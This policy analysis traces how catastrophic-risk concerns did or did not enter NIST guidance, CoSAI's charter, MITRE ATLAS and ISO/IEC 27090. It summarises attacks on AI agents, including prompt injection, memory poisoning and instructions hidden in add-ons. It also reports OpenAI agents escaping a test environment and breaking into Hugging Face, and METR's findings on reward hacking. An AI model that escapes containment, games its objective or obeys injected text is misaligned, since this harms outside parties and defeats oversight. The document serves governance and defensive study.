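In February 2024 IAPS answered NIST's request for information with seven recommendations, published as *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2024). One was to treat threat modelling as essential, since red teams otherwise don't know what to look for. Threat modelling means working out step by step how an AI system could lead to a catastrophe, who would cause it and which capabilities they would need.

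They also asked for guidance on "adversary simulation", in which a skilled team plays a determined and well-resourced attacker, for weeks or months if necessary. Their example was a RAND exercise in which 14 teams of three each planned a biological attack. Some teams had an LLM and the internet, while a control group had only the internet. Experts judged the plans, and comparing the two groups showed how much the model added to what a malicious person could already do.

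Another recommendation was that developers keep incident response plans for dangerous capabilities, including risks from a model's autonomy, and be able to make "deployment corrections", up to taking a model out of service. Ee and colleagues wanted layers of protection that fail independently. They cited the Fukushima nuclear plant, where one tsunami disabled the external power lines, emergency generators and several backup batteries. The other recommendations called for access and independence for outside evaluators, safety work earlier in development, and clear definitions of the different activities that people call red-teaming.

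The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote its own profile of NIST's framework. Tony Barrett, whom Cihon had cited as an example for his work with NIST, published it with two colleagues in 2023. The profile covers general-purpose AI and identifies which parts of the framework deserve priority. According to Ee and colleagues, these include estimating the likelihood and size of each impact, measuring the most significant risks first, and documenting risks that can't be measured. IAPS asked NIST to set similar priorities in its own companion document. Like NIST's profile, the Berkeley profile is voluntary, but it carries much less authority.

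### What NIST put in the documents

The order called for the first three NIST documents in the table below. NIST was already working on the fourth, a vocabulary of attacks on AI.

| Document | CBRN misuse | Loss of control | Theft of model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) | One of twelve risks | Not among the twelve risks | Briefly, under information security |
| Secure development profile (SP 800-218A) | Not a subject of its practices | Not a subject of its practices | Yes, as an asset to protect |
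| Misuse guidelines (AI 800-1, drafts) | Yes, throughout | Only in the order's definition | Yes, tied to misuse |
| Adversarial machine learning taxonomy (AI 100-2) | Not a class of attack | Not a class of attack | Model extraction through queries |

The Generative AI Profile lists its twelve risks alphabetically, so CBRN comes first. The entry counts as a mild catastrophic-risk provision. NIST cited research in which LLMs gave people little help in planning biological attacks beyond what a search engine offered, and it recommended monitoring. One of the studies was the RAND exercise that IAPS had recommended as a method. NIST limited its conclusion to the models available when the researchers ran the studies, so it is weak evidence about later ones.

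Loss of control is missing from the profile because NIST included only risks with existing empirical evidence and left out "speculative risks" that more advanced future systems might pose. Many safety researchers would object to that rule because they want precautions in place before there is such evidence. The list of risks mentions that a cyberattack could compromise model weights, but not what a thief might do with them.

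SP 800-218A adapts NIST's existing advice on secure software development to AI models. Its recommendation that developers protect weights from unauthorised access and modification is conventional, because the document covers how to build a model securely and gives no guidance on whether releasing the model would be dangerous.

AI 100-2 gives security people common names for attacks such as data poisoning and model extraction, in which an attacker learns about a model's inner workings by sending it many queries. The taxonomy covers only attacks on a model by an adversary, so it leaves out models that pursue aims of their own. The March 2025 edition lists staff of the US AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart among its authors, but the vocabulary they helped write does not require or recommend any action.

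NIST went furthest in AI 800-1, whose first draft is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). It recommends that developers draw up "threat profiles", each linking a dangerous capability to a type of attacker and a malicious task. CBRN weapons are among the misuses to consider. It also says developers should estimate a model's capabilities before building it, decide how much risk is acceptable, and release the model only if the risk stays within that limit.

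One of the draft's seven objectives concerns model theft. If a model would be dangerous if stolen, the developer should "adjust or halt" development until the risk of theft is under control. Unlike OWASP in 2023, NIST tied theft to misuse, including misuse involving weapons that could kill on a large scale. Its clause therefore counts as a catastrophic-risk provision, even though it doesn't single out states as the thieves.

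The draft addresses loss of control much less. It covers deliberate misuse by people and excludes accidental harms. NIST quoted the order's definition, which mentions evading human control, but none of the seven objectives deals with a model that evades control on its own. The order had named this danger as plainly as biological weapons, so a presidential mandate was not enough to get a subject into the guidance.

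### "CBRN Information" becomes "CBRN Information or Capabilities"

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works to prevent pandemics and biological attacks, commented on the April 2024 draft of the Generative AI Profile. It counts as a safety-motivated participant, though it is more a biosecurity organisation than an AI safety group, because it took part to reduce the risk of AI-enabled catastrophe. Its comment is a good test of influence because it asked for a specific change of wording.

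The draft had a risk category called "CBRN Information", which covered easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *NIST AI 6001, Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security argued that the category was too broad because it would include general facts about anthrax, which is a natural disease as well as a weapon. The Center also argued that it was too narrow because an AI system might coach a novice through laboratory work, or direct robots that make a pathogen from scratch, and neither is simply a matter of information.

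| Point | April 2024 draft | Johns Hopkins request, June 2024 | Final text, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the risk | CBRN Information | CBRN Capabilities | CBRN Information or Capabilities |
| What AI might provide | Information | Any capability that could enable harm to society as a whole | Information or "design capabilities" |
| Loose wording | "dangerous biological materials" | Too broad and poorly defined | "dangerous materials or agents" |
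| Four kinds of weapon | One category | Separate them | One category |
| Automated laboratories | Monitor AI systems' access to data and tools | Evaluate and guard against robotic synthesis | Monitor access to data and tools |

NIST changed the title and the definition to include the word Johns Hopkins had requested. It did not adopt the proposed threshold of harm to society, it kept the four kinds of weapon together, and it broadened the phrase that Johns Hopkins had called too broad. On robotic laboratories, NIST maintained that physically making a weapon would still require expertise, materials and infrastructure.

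The request is best described as "adopted in part". The executive order can explain why the profile has a CBRN category, but the order's text was the same in April as in July, so it can't by itself explain why NIST changed the category's name. NIST made a matching change within eight weeks of the request, which is fairly good evidence that the comment contributed.

This does not prove that Johns Hopkins caused the change, because others may have asked for the same thing. Johns Hopkins supported its case with the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, published in May 2024, which describes several ways in which AI might help with biological weapons beyond supplying information. The final profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024), cites that report for a way of grouping risks, so NIST's staff could have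 found the idea there. The profile's acknowledgements thank "the community" without connecting any commenter to a change.

Johns Hopkins also complained that the draft's recommended actions on CBRN dealt only with training data, and asked for safeguards at every stage up to and after deployment. The misuse guidelines, which NIST released on the same day as the final profile, cover all those stages. This looks like coincidence, because the order had already called for such guidelines and NIST must have been well into writing them by June.

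### The IAPS recommendations and the misuse guidelines

The IAPS submission predates the first draft of the misuse guidelines by almost six months. Several of its recommendations have close counterparts in that draft. The second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), weakened some of those counterparts.

| IAPS recommendation, February 2024 | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
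|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Threat profiles with a capability, an actor and a task | Kept, with the chain of tasks that leads to harm |
| Simulation of well-resourced attackers | Red team compared with the attacker in skill, resources and time | Kept |
| Incident response for CBRN, cyber and autonomy | Response plans for misuse only | Kept, with a milder example |
| Independent outside evaluators | Rely on independent external red teams | Independence is one factor among several |
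| Safety work earlier in development | Estimate capabilities before development | Kept |
| Layers that fail independently | No such practice | Safeguards at several stages |
| Distinct types of red-teaming | One definition, taken from the order | The same definition |

Several of these ideas were already common. Security engineers have used threat modelling for decades, and the order itself called for red-teaming. Credit for the threat profiles may belong to AI companies rather than safety groups, because NIST cited the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a smaller company, Magic, in its notes on the list of profiles a developer should document.

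The clearest documented link in these four documents between safety researchers and a provision on catastrophic misuse concerns incident response. NIST advised developers to plan for new kinds of misuse and for how they would respond, "such as restricting access to the model or strengthening safeguards". The note to that sentence cites *Deployment Corrections*, a 2023 IAPS paper by O'Brien, Ee and Williams. All three also signed the February submission, which quotes the paper on the same point.

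It's still a modest result. The citation shows that NIST used the paper, but NIST's staff could have known it without reading the submission. Incident response is also standard practice in cybersecurity, so some provision on it would very likely have appeared anyway. IAPS's own additions were the model's autonomy as a trigger and the option of withdrawing a model, and NIST left autonomy out. In the second draft, NIST kept the citation but removed "restricting access" from the sentence and changed the example to "strengthening safeguards or implementing new ones". An appendix still lists rolling back or discontinuing a model as a possible response to extreme risk.

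In its first draft, NIST also advised developers to begin testing for dangerous capabilities with methods that need few resources, and to move to more intensive ones if the results were unclear. It cited a Berkeley paper, Barrett and colleagues' *Benchmark Early and Red Team Often* (2024). The second draft keeps the recommendation but drops the citation, so someone reading only that draft would have no reason to connect the advice with Berkeley.

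RAND's report on securing model weights fared better, since NIST cites it on theft in both drafts. Such citations suggest that publishing a usable method may have been at least as effective as submitting a comment. NIST had a short deadline and needed material it could cite.

### Rival claims to the second draft

Groups on more than one side took credit for the changes NIST made in January 2025. In *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risk, welcomed several changes "aligned with our earlier feedback", such as greater detail on timelines. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched to promote open AI development, wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. Both claims are self-reported, and both could be true. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024, updated 2026)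 reports that the second draft incorporated feedback from more than 70 experts.

Some of NIST's changes moved toward what safety groups wanted, and others moved away from it. NIST added long appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse, which safety groups would welcome. The appendix on chemical and biological misuse distinguishes states, with their expert scientists and specialised facilities, from lone actors and violent groups. NIST could have added this material without being prompted by comments, because a presidential memorandum of October 2024 had told the AI Safety Institute to issue guidance on testing dual-use models and managing their risks. NIST cites the memorandum as one of the bases for the new draft.

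Elsewhere, NIST softened the text. It changed the objective "Manage the risks of model theft" to "Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary)". In the first draft, NIST advised developers to set a risk threshold for each threat profile, but in the second it advises them to match expected capabilities with suitable safeguards. NIST had also listed not developing a model as an option if nobody could control its risks, while the later draft goes only as far as "delaying the development of the model". NIST kept the advice to halt work when weights are not secure enough, and added two-party control, under which no employee can access the weights alone.

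Some of the milder passages resemble what industry had requested. SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, wanted NIST to label practices as "aspirational" where technical guidance did not yet exist. NIST didn't use the label, but it added a note that some objectives may be hard to achieve fully with current science. It also stated that the guidelines apply only to *marginal* risk, the additional danger a model creates beyond what existing tools allow, and cited work by Kapoor and colleagues on the societal impact of open models. Developers of open models have an obvious interest in such a comparison. But IAPS had also wanted a baseline, in the form of its control groups, so the focus on marginal risk did not clearly favor one side.

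Organizations outside the AI safety field also raised what sound like safety concerns. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, asked NIST in *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) to address misuse that cascades through networks of AI agents and to include a mechanism for reporting incidents. If NIST had added either in response, an observer who looked only at the topic could easily have credited a safety group.

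### What became of the documents

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, five days after NIST released the second misuse draft. The Generative AI Profile and SP 800-218A, which NIST had already finished, remained final publications, and NIST updated the Profile's catalogue entry as recently as April 2026. NIST published a new edition of AI 100-2 two months after the revocation.

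AI 800-1 was the most vulnerable document, because it was unfinished and cited the order as part of its basis. Comments on it continued to arrive in March 2025. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security sent *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) arrived the day before the deadline. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, also responded, in *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). NIST later renamed the institute that had written the draft, dropping "Safety" from its name.

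The AI 800-1 guidelines probably never got beyond the second draft, though the evidence is thin. In the 2026 update to his article, Werner described them as a draft still active in August 2025, but another page on the same website calls them final. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* announces only the second draft. If NIST did stop there, the strongest provisions on catastrophic misuse from this period remain a proposal, and there was no later version for the March 2025 comments to influence.

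## CoSAI and MITRE ATLAS: what their definitions of scope let in, 2024 to 2026

CoSAI launched on July 18, 2024, eight days before NIST released the first draft of its misuse guidelines. Adkins and Venables (2024), in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*, wrote that Google, their employer, had spent the previous year assembling the coalition. No executive order put catastrophic risk on CoSAI's agenda, as one had for NIST, so the founders' definition of scope largely determined which subjects could come up. MITRE ATLAS is limited in a different way, because its entries describe what an adversary does to an AI system.

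### Three cases under CoSAI's charter

CoSAI called its scope "broad by design". It covers building, integrating, deploying and operating AI systems securely, to reduce security risks specific to AI. The charter's examples are model theft, data poisoning, prompt injection, "scaled abuse prevention", and several attacks that extract private or confidential information from a model. CoSAI excluded content safety, which is the problem of stopping a model from producing harmful material. The exclusions it listed are misinformation, hallucinations, hateful or abusive content, bias, malware generation, phishing content and "other topics in the domain of content safety".

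CoSAI's charter includes "stealing the model" in its scope, which clearly covers a state intelligence service copying the weights of a frontier model. But the charter permits work on theft without requiring it, and none of the three founding workstreams set out to prevent it. The closest was the software supply chain workstream, which planned to extend SLSA, a framework for recording where software came from and who handled it, to AI models. Cryptographic records of this kind can show that nobody has tampered with a model since its creation, but not that nobody has copied it, because copying leaves the original unchanged.

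Help with a biological weapon is harder to fit into CoSAI's scope. A model's instructions for growing a pathogen are harmful content, much like the malware and phishing messages that CoSAI excluded by name. Two of the charter's examples, "scaled abuse prevention" and prompt injection, might still bring part of the problem into scope. CoSAI did not define "scaled abuse prevention". It probably refers to people who misuse a service in bulk, for instance through thousands of fake accounts, whereas somebody who wants a weapon may need only one account. If a user writes a prompt that gets past a model's refusals, CoSAI could treat that as a security problem and work on stopping it, but the information the user wanted would stay out of scope.

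A contributor could argue that CoSAI's charter allows work on agents that act against their operators, but no sentence in it calls for such work. The general wording is wide enough, because such an agent would be a risk specific to AI that arises while a company is operating the system. Nor is it one of the content problems that the charter excludes. However, in all of CoSAI's examples somebody attacks or abuses a model, and the only malfunction the charter mentions, hallucination, is excluded.

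There are decent reasons for a scope like this. Security engineers know how to protect a server, but most couldn't tell which laboratory instructions are dangerous. CoSAI also planned to coordinate with other groups, including the Frontier Model Forum, to avoid duplicating their work. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded that forum a year earlier and all four joined CoSAI, so they may have expected to deal with catastrophic risk through the forum. CoSAI's charter contains no provision on catastrophic risk. It leaves room to add one on theft by states and perhaps one on disobedient agents, but very little room for one on biological weapons.

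### Sponsors, outsiders and the two AI labs

A safety non-profit that wanted a different scope would have to persuade the sponsors, who hold all but one of the votes on the governing board. The board decides which workstreams exist.

CoSAI's technical steering committee has seats for non-profits, and outsiders can also gain influence as maintainers. According to CoSAI, the committee can appoint any contributor as a maintainer, with or without a link to a sponsor. Maintainers review proposed changes, prepare releases and sort through reported issues for their part of the project. A committee seat or a maintainer role would help someone who wanted to add a paragraph on state attackers to a paper about protecting models, but neither would be enough to start a workstream on loss of control.

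A safety group could also write its own supplement on catastrophic risk to a CoSAI paper without going through the board. CoSAI publishes its documents under a Creative Commons licence (CC BY 4.0), which lets anyone adapt and republish them with credit. The supplement would lack the board's approval, though, which is a large part of what an industry coalition's guidance has to offer.

Anthropic and OpenAI were founding members of CoSAI, with Google, Amazon, Chainguard, Cisco, Cohere, GenLab, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA, PayPal and Wiz. Both labs have public policies on catastrophic risk, so people who took that risk seriously had access to CoSAI from the start. If every founder became a sponsor, the two labs had two of the fourteen votes. After a year, OASIS Open (2025) counted more than 45 partner organisations.

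OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Forms Technical Steering Committee* (2024) announced in October that CoSAI had elected J.R. Rao of IBM and Akila Srinivasan of Anthropic to lead the committee, which oversees releases and manages the workstreams with their chairs. An Anthropic employee was therefore better placed to raise catastrophic risk than any outside researcher. But Anthropic also sells models to businesses that worry about prompt injection, and that alone is reason to want good security guidance. No public record connects Srinivasan or Anthropic to a proposal on catastrophic risk at CoSAI.

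CoSAI's *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor* (2026) lists ten Premier Sponsors, and neither lab is among them. Their absence doesn't show that they have left or lost their votes, because the list also omits Cisco, whose Omar Santos co-chairs the governing board.

None of CoSAI's founders or Premier Sponsors is an AI safety organisation. But those lists cover fewer than half of its partners and omit unaffiliated contributors and appointed seat holders, so a safety researcher could have taken part without being listed.

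### Offensive cyber capabilities and responsible scaling policies

CoSAI's workstream for defenders came closer to frontier risk than its list of examples did. The workstream was to identify the investments needed to counter the offensive cyber capabilities of "current and potential AI models". NIST left speculative risks from future systems out of its Generative AI Profile, but CoSAI intended to prepare for models that nobody had built yet. Its framework would scale up defences as models gained "pivotal" new offensive abilities.

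This plan is compatible with the exclusion of malware generation. Under the charter, CoSAI could help a hospital defend itself against malware that an AI system wrote, but it would not advise the AI developer on how to stop the model from writing malware. The plan therefore dealt with dangerous capabilities only by helping potential victims defend themselves, and it did not mention mass casualties or state attackers.

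CoSAI later described the work in milder terms in its public code repository, giving the workstream's aim as addressing the security impacts of AI use "by business applications, attackers, and defenders", though it still mentions offensive advances in AI models. The planned outputs were teaching material on AI-driven attacks, advice on preventing the abuse of public LLMs, and guidance on building AI red teams. The advice on abuse would interest a safety researcher most, because it would have to deal with the models themselves as well as their victims. OASIS Open wrote in July 2025 that the workstreams had produced "practical frameworks and research" on securing AI systems, which is too general to show whether the promised framework for "potential" models was among them.

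The other plan was a proposed deliverable of the governance workstream, "responsible scaling policies". These policies set out how an AI developer will strengthen its safeguards as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic published the first in 2023, with thresholds covering catastrophic misuse and models that act autonomously. A CoSAI text on such policies could have made industry guidance address catastrophic risk directly.

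The phrase makes Anthropic a likely source, and the charter allows members to contribute their existing work, as Google might with its Secure AI Framework. But CoSAI doesn't name who suggested the deliverable. It may also have meant something more modest by the phrase, since the other two proposed deliverables would be useful to any large company that uses AI: recommendations for executive risk committees and a rubric for judging whether an organisation is ready to launch an AI product. If Anthropic did propose the deliverable, the credit would go to an AI company rather than a safety group.

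The proposal seems to have stalled. CoSAI's website listed it when there were three workstreams, and the wording was the same after CoSAI added a fourth. Organisations often leave old plans on their websites, so this is weak evidence of what happened internally. Still, the available evidence doesn't support crediting anyone with scaling policy text from CoSAI.

CoSAI also renamed the governance workstream. It was "AI Security and Privacy Governance" in the charter, "AI Risk Governance" on the early website, and "AI Security Risk Governance" on the later website, where CoSAI also described the workstream's list of risks and controls as "security-focused". "AI Risk Governance" could cover any kind of risk, including those that scaling policies address. Those risks fit slightly less well under the latest name.

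The fourth workstream covers agents. Its goals are to update threat models for the ways people use AI, and to find secure designs for agents and the infrastructure around them. A threat model could include the agent itself as a possible adversary, but CoSAI's stated goals don't mention this. These descriptions all cover planned work, and the resulting papers may go further. CoSAI's guidance may therefore include a catastrophic-risk provision even though the plans don't.

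The definitions of scope could still change. CoSAI was a founding participant in MOSAIC, a forum of bodies that write AI security guidance, and MOSAIC planned to agree on definitions of "safety, security, and risk", according to GlobeNewswire's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026).

### How an attack becomes an ATLAS entry

MITRE and Microsoft launched the first version of ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) in 2020 (Help Net Security, *MITRE partners with Microsoft to address generative AI security risks*, 2023).

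The ATLAS case study of MathGPT, an application that used the language model GPT-3 to answer mathematics questions, shows how the parts of the catalogue fit together. Somebody found that a prompt injection could make MathGPT reveal settings from the computer it ran on, including the secret key it used to pay for GPT-3. A thief could have run up charges on that key. The prompt injection is a technique, and getting the key serves the tactic that MITRE calls Credential Access. A mitigation would have made the technique fail or do less damage.

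In September 2025 the catalogue contained 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). That edition also introduced a "maturity" grade for the evidence behind each technique:

- *Feasible* means that someone has shown the technique to work in a research or academic setting.
- *Demonstrated* means that it worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
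- *Realized* means that a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

MITRE is stricter about ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on computer systems in general. It wants behaviour observed in real adversaries, and it won't add a technique for an example that an existing one covers. ATLAS needs the looser rule because few people had attacked AI systems in earnest when it began, although some had. MITRE (2023) cites a case study in which criminals deceived a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system, causing losses of more than $77 million.

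The looser rule also matters for safety research, much of which is done in laboratories. If an experiment shows that a model will disable its own monitoring, a lack of real incidents would not keep the result out of ATLAS. Safety researchers routinely meet the standard of evidence for the "feasible" grade. It is harder to decide whether a model acting for its own reasons counts as an adversary.

### Agents as victims

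Most of ATLAS's material on agents comes from the security industry. Zenity had compiled the AI Agents Attack Matrix, an open-source list of ways to attack agents, and worked with MITRE to adapt entries from it. ATLAS's September 2025 edition added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, many of them from this collaboration. In one, AI Agent Context Poisoning, an attacker plants text in an agent's memory to influence what the agent does later. In others, attackers read an agent's configuration to learn which tools it has, collect the passwords stored there, or have the agent send data out through its own tools.

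Zenity Labs describes an attack that produced several ATLAS entries. An employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, for a supplier's bank details. An attacker has manipulated the assistant's prompt so that it answers with the attacker's account number and cites real-looking files. The employee then pays the wrong account. Zenity and MITRE divided the attack into steps and added several of them to ATLAS as new techniques. MITRE could then give defenders a separate countermeasure for each step instead of a general warning about fraud.

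This method requires an attacker whose aims explain the steps. In Zenity's example, every stage makes sense because the attacker wants the money. Zenity likewise described its contributions to the first update of 2026 as a record of how adversaries target agents' autonomy.

MITRE's work on OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks on its users' computers without continuous supervision, is the best candidate for an exception. In a report dated February 9, 2026, MITRE (2026) presented four case studies and seven techniques that it considered unique to OpenClaw. Many of the weaknesses it found would also concern someone worried about the agent's own behaviour. OpenClaw could delete files or use passwords without asking anyone, and it stored web pages and its user's instructions in the same memory without marking which to trust.

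In each of the four case studies, however, security researchers played the attacker. In the first, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet and used a chat window to take over an agent. In the second, researchers hid instructions in an add-on for the agent that drew more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. The third attack began with a single click on a malicious link. In the fourth, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer used a web page to plant lasting instructions in the agent, which would make it follow commands from a remote server.

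The report mentions alignment once, when it lists as a weakness that OpenClaw relies on an outside language model without anyone checking the model's fine-tuning data or "safety alignment". But MITRE filed this under supply chain compromise, a technique in which an attacker tampers with a component before the victim installs it. The mitigation is to control access to stored models and data, which would keep out an attacker but would not help if the model's own developer trained it badly. That problem calls for testing how the model behaves, which the entry does not include.

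Two ATLAS techniques describe actions that a disobedient agent with aims of its own might also take. Modify AI Agent Configuration covers switching off the agent's security features, and Escape to Host covers running its commands outside the environment meant to contain them. MITRE attributes the first to malicious instructions that reach the agent and the second to malicious data that forces its commands out, so neither entry is a catastrophic-risk provision. A defender could still detect the behaviour whatever its cause. Some mitigations elsewhere in the report, such as human approval of destructive actions, would also restrain a disobedient agent, as would OWASP's remedies for Excessive Agency.

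Trend Micro, a security company that sponsors CoSAI, pointed out in 2024 that ATLAS "doesn't address Rogue AI directly". It added that several techniques in the catalogue, including prompt injection and model poisoning, can be used to subvert an AI system. The agent entries of 2025 and 2026 describe more ways for somebody to turn an agent against its owner, and the agent is a victim in all of them.

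### A break-in without a human attacker

In 2026, agents running on OpenAI models escaped from a restricted environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Investigators believed the agents chose Hugging Face because it might hold information that would help them complete the test, as Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* reports. The magazine classes this as reward hacking, in which an AI system achieves the result it is scored on by a method its designers didn't intend.

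The table compares the break-in with MITRE's case study of the poisoned OpenClaw add-on.

| | Poisoned OpenClaw add-on | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Researchers playing an attacker | OpenAI's agents, during a test |
| What they wanted | To run their own code on a user's machine | Information useful for completing the test |
| How they got in | Instructions hidden in a download | Escape from the test environment, then movement between Hugging Face's systems |
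| Role of the AI agent | Victim | Intruder |
| What would help | Tighter permissions for the agent's tools | Tighter containment, and a test that doesn't reward break-ins |

Much of the break-in would fit easily into ATLAS. The agents gained access, moved from one system to another and looked for useful information, as human intruders do. The three maturity grades don't require a threat actor to be human, so MITRE could describe each step as a technique and even call it "realized" if it accepted the agents as the threat actor and Hugging Face's infrastructure as an AI system.

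The cause would be harder to record. Infosecurity Magazine lists conditions that make this kind of unintended hacking more likely: the task is difficult or impossible to do honestly, only the final answer counts, the agents have a wide range of tools, and harm to outsiders doesn't affect the score. The test's designers set these conditions, not an adversary, so a catalogue of adversary techniques has no obvious place for them. MITRE could list better test design as a mitigation, but it would first need a technique to attach it to, and "pursues a high score" describes a motive rather than a technique.

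It is also hard to say what defenders should fix. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that when a model finds and uses access it shouldn't have, "there's no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish". The same agent may behave differently the next time, so defenders may have no fixed pattern to search for. Instructing the model not to misbehave isn't a reliable fix either. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, found in 2025 that telling models not to reward-hack had a negligible effect.

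Krell was commenting on the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which more than 120 technology organisations proposed in August 2026. Companies would use it to report AI incidents and near misses in confidence, and a report could cover the model, its safeguards, the monitoring and the people in charge. Krell expected near misses to be the most valuable part, because an agent that probes a boundary and fails rarely makes the news. The incidents reported would not have to involve an adversary. MITRE could collect such cases in the incident-sharing database it runs alongside ATLAS, without first deciding whether a model can be a threat actor.

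A separate category for incidents without an attacker can also leave operators unsure which guidance applies. An October 2026 document by NIST and two US security agencies excludes actions that an attacker caused through prompt injection, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. When an agent starts to misbehave, its operator may not know for days whether an attacker caused it.

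### Who has contributed to ATLAS

Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for their part in the phase of ATLAS work that ran from 2024 to April 2026. Five are banks, among them Citigroup and Lloyds Banking Group, and four are security companies. The rest include Microsoft, Siemens, Verizon Business and a hospital operator, HCA Healthcare. None is an AI safety organisation, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is among them. The practical work followed the members' needs. The team's first instructions for rehearsing attacks on AI systems covered prompt injection against company chatbots.

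These 16 are only part of the community. MITRE was already working with well over 100 government, academic and industry organisations in 2023, and individuals can also submit case studies. A safety researcher may be among them. But the companies and researchers that MITRE and Zenity name in connection with the agent techniques all come from the security field, and no safety organisation has a documented link to any of those techniques.

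ATLAS also has no visible counterpart to the companion catalogue of AI-assisted attacks that Ee and colleagues at IAPS proposed in 2023. MITRE's additions since then mostly describe attacks on AI models and agents. The 16 members had a direct interest in that choice, since a bank that deploys an agent needs to know how someone might hijack it. IAPS's catalogue would have been more useful to governments and frontier model developers, and Microsoft was the only large AI developer among the members.

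Proposing an ATLAS entry has become easier. During the same phase of work, MITRE set up new procedures for submitting techniques, mitigations and case studies, and moved to monthly releases. METR's experiments on reward hacking would be a reasonable first submission. They took place in a research setting, which is enough for the "feasible" grade, but MITRE would have to decide whether the model in them was an adversary.

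## Formal AI security standards at ISO/IEC and in Europe, 2022 to 2026

ISO and IEC spent four years on ISO/IEC 27090, their standard on security threats to AI systems, which a committee began in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. MITRE, by contrast, can add a new attack to ATLAS in its next monthly release. *AI security standard 27090*, a post on a website about ISO's security standards, attributes the delay to the effort of getting everyone involved to agree. A safety researcher who wanted to add a clause would have had to join the committee before most people had used a chatbot, or join after it had settled the document's scope.

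### What a seat costs

Each country that takes an interest in an ISO project runs a *mirror committee*, which follows the international work, nominates experts and decides how the country will vote. A safety organisation that wants a new clause has to persuade its mirror committee and then the experts from other countries.

A committee can also admit an outside organisation as a *liaison*, whose experts may read drafts, attend meetings and propose text, but not vote. OWASP has this relationship with CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies. A small safety non-profit could apply for the same status, but would first have to convince the committee that it could contribute.

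Working drafts circulate inside the committee, so outsiders see the text late, normally when national bodies open a draft for comment. In Germany, the April 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 27090, ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity* (2025), cost at least €74.40, and the comment period ended on July 9. The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity* (2026), cost at least €233.60 in June 2026, when countries could still approve or reject the text but hardly change it. Confidentiality is a bigger problem than these prices, which wouldn't stop a determined non-profit. It also makes influence hard to trace, because ISO, unlike NIST, does not publish the comments.

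The main burden of standards work is time. Rob van der Veer of Software Improvement Group, a Dutch company that assesses software, represents OWASP in several of these committees. In *CEN/CENELEC Liaison summary*, a message to OWASP's board, van der Veer (2024) listed his existing work: taking part in the European working group and in ISO's work on 27090, running an OWASP project on AI security, and coordinating its 50 experts. He asked the board not to make him manage OWASP's links with standards bodies as well. A safety organisation with five researchers would struggle to spare one of them for several years of this work, particularly if it could not know whether any of its text would stay in the final standard.

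### Standards that start from an attacker

ISO/IEC 27090 covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, with about a page on each explaining what the attack is, what it could do to the organisation, and how to detect and mitigate it. IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), an independent commentary, lists among them poisoned training data, inputs crafted to mislead a model, attacks that reveal training data, model theft and prompt injection. ISO and IEC wrote the standard for organisations of every type and size, so it gives frontier developers the same guidance as town councils that use chatbots.

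Neither the published scope nor IsecT's summary contains a provision on catastrophic risk. Model theft appears as the loss of valuable intellectual property. The "motivated and capable adversaries" that IsecT describes could include states, but IsecT mentions no requirement specific to them.

IsecT complained that the standard largely disregards accidents, design flaws and insiders. It said the standard covers threats that concern the owner of an AI system, but not the harm that people might do to others with one. It also noted that the standard excludes AI systems attacking other AI systems, which it called "robot wars". On this reading, the standard doesn't cover the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, because the AI system harmed somebody other than its owner. This is one reviewer's reading, but it fits the official scope, which is limited to threats and compromises "specific to"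 AI systems.

The companion standard, ISO/IEC 27091, covers privacy. ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity and Privacy — Artificial Intelligence — Privacy protection* gives its scope as helping organisations identify privacy risks over an AI system's life, judge their consequences and treat the risks. *ISO/IEC 27091 AI privacy DIS* (2025) reported that national bodies had until February 25, 2026 to vote on the draft. The project reached the final-draft stage on July 13. The scope does not cover frontier models, state attackers or disobedient AI, so a safety researcher would have had little reason to spend time on the standard.

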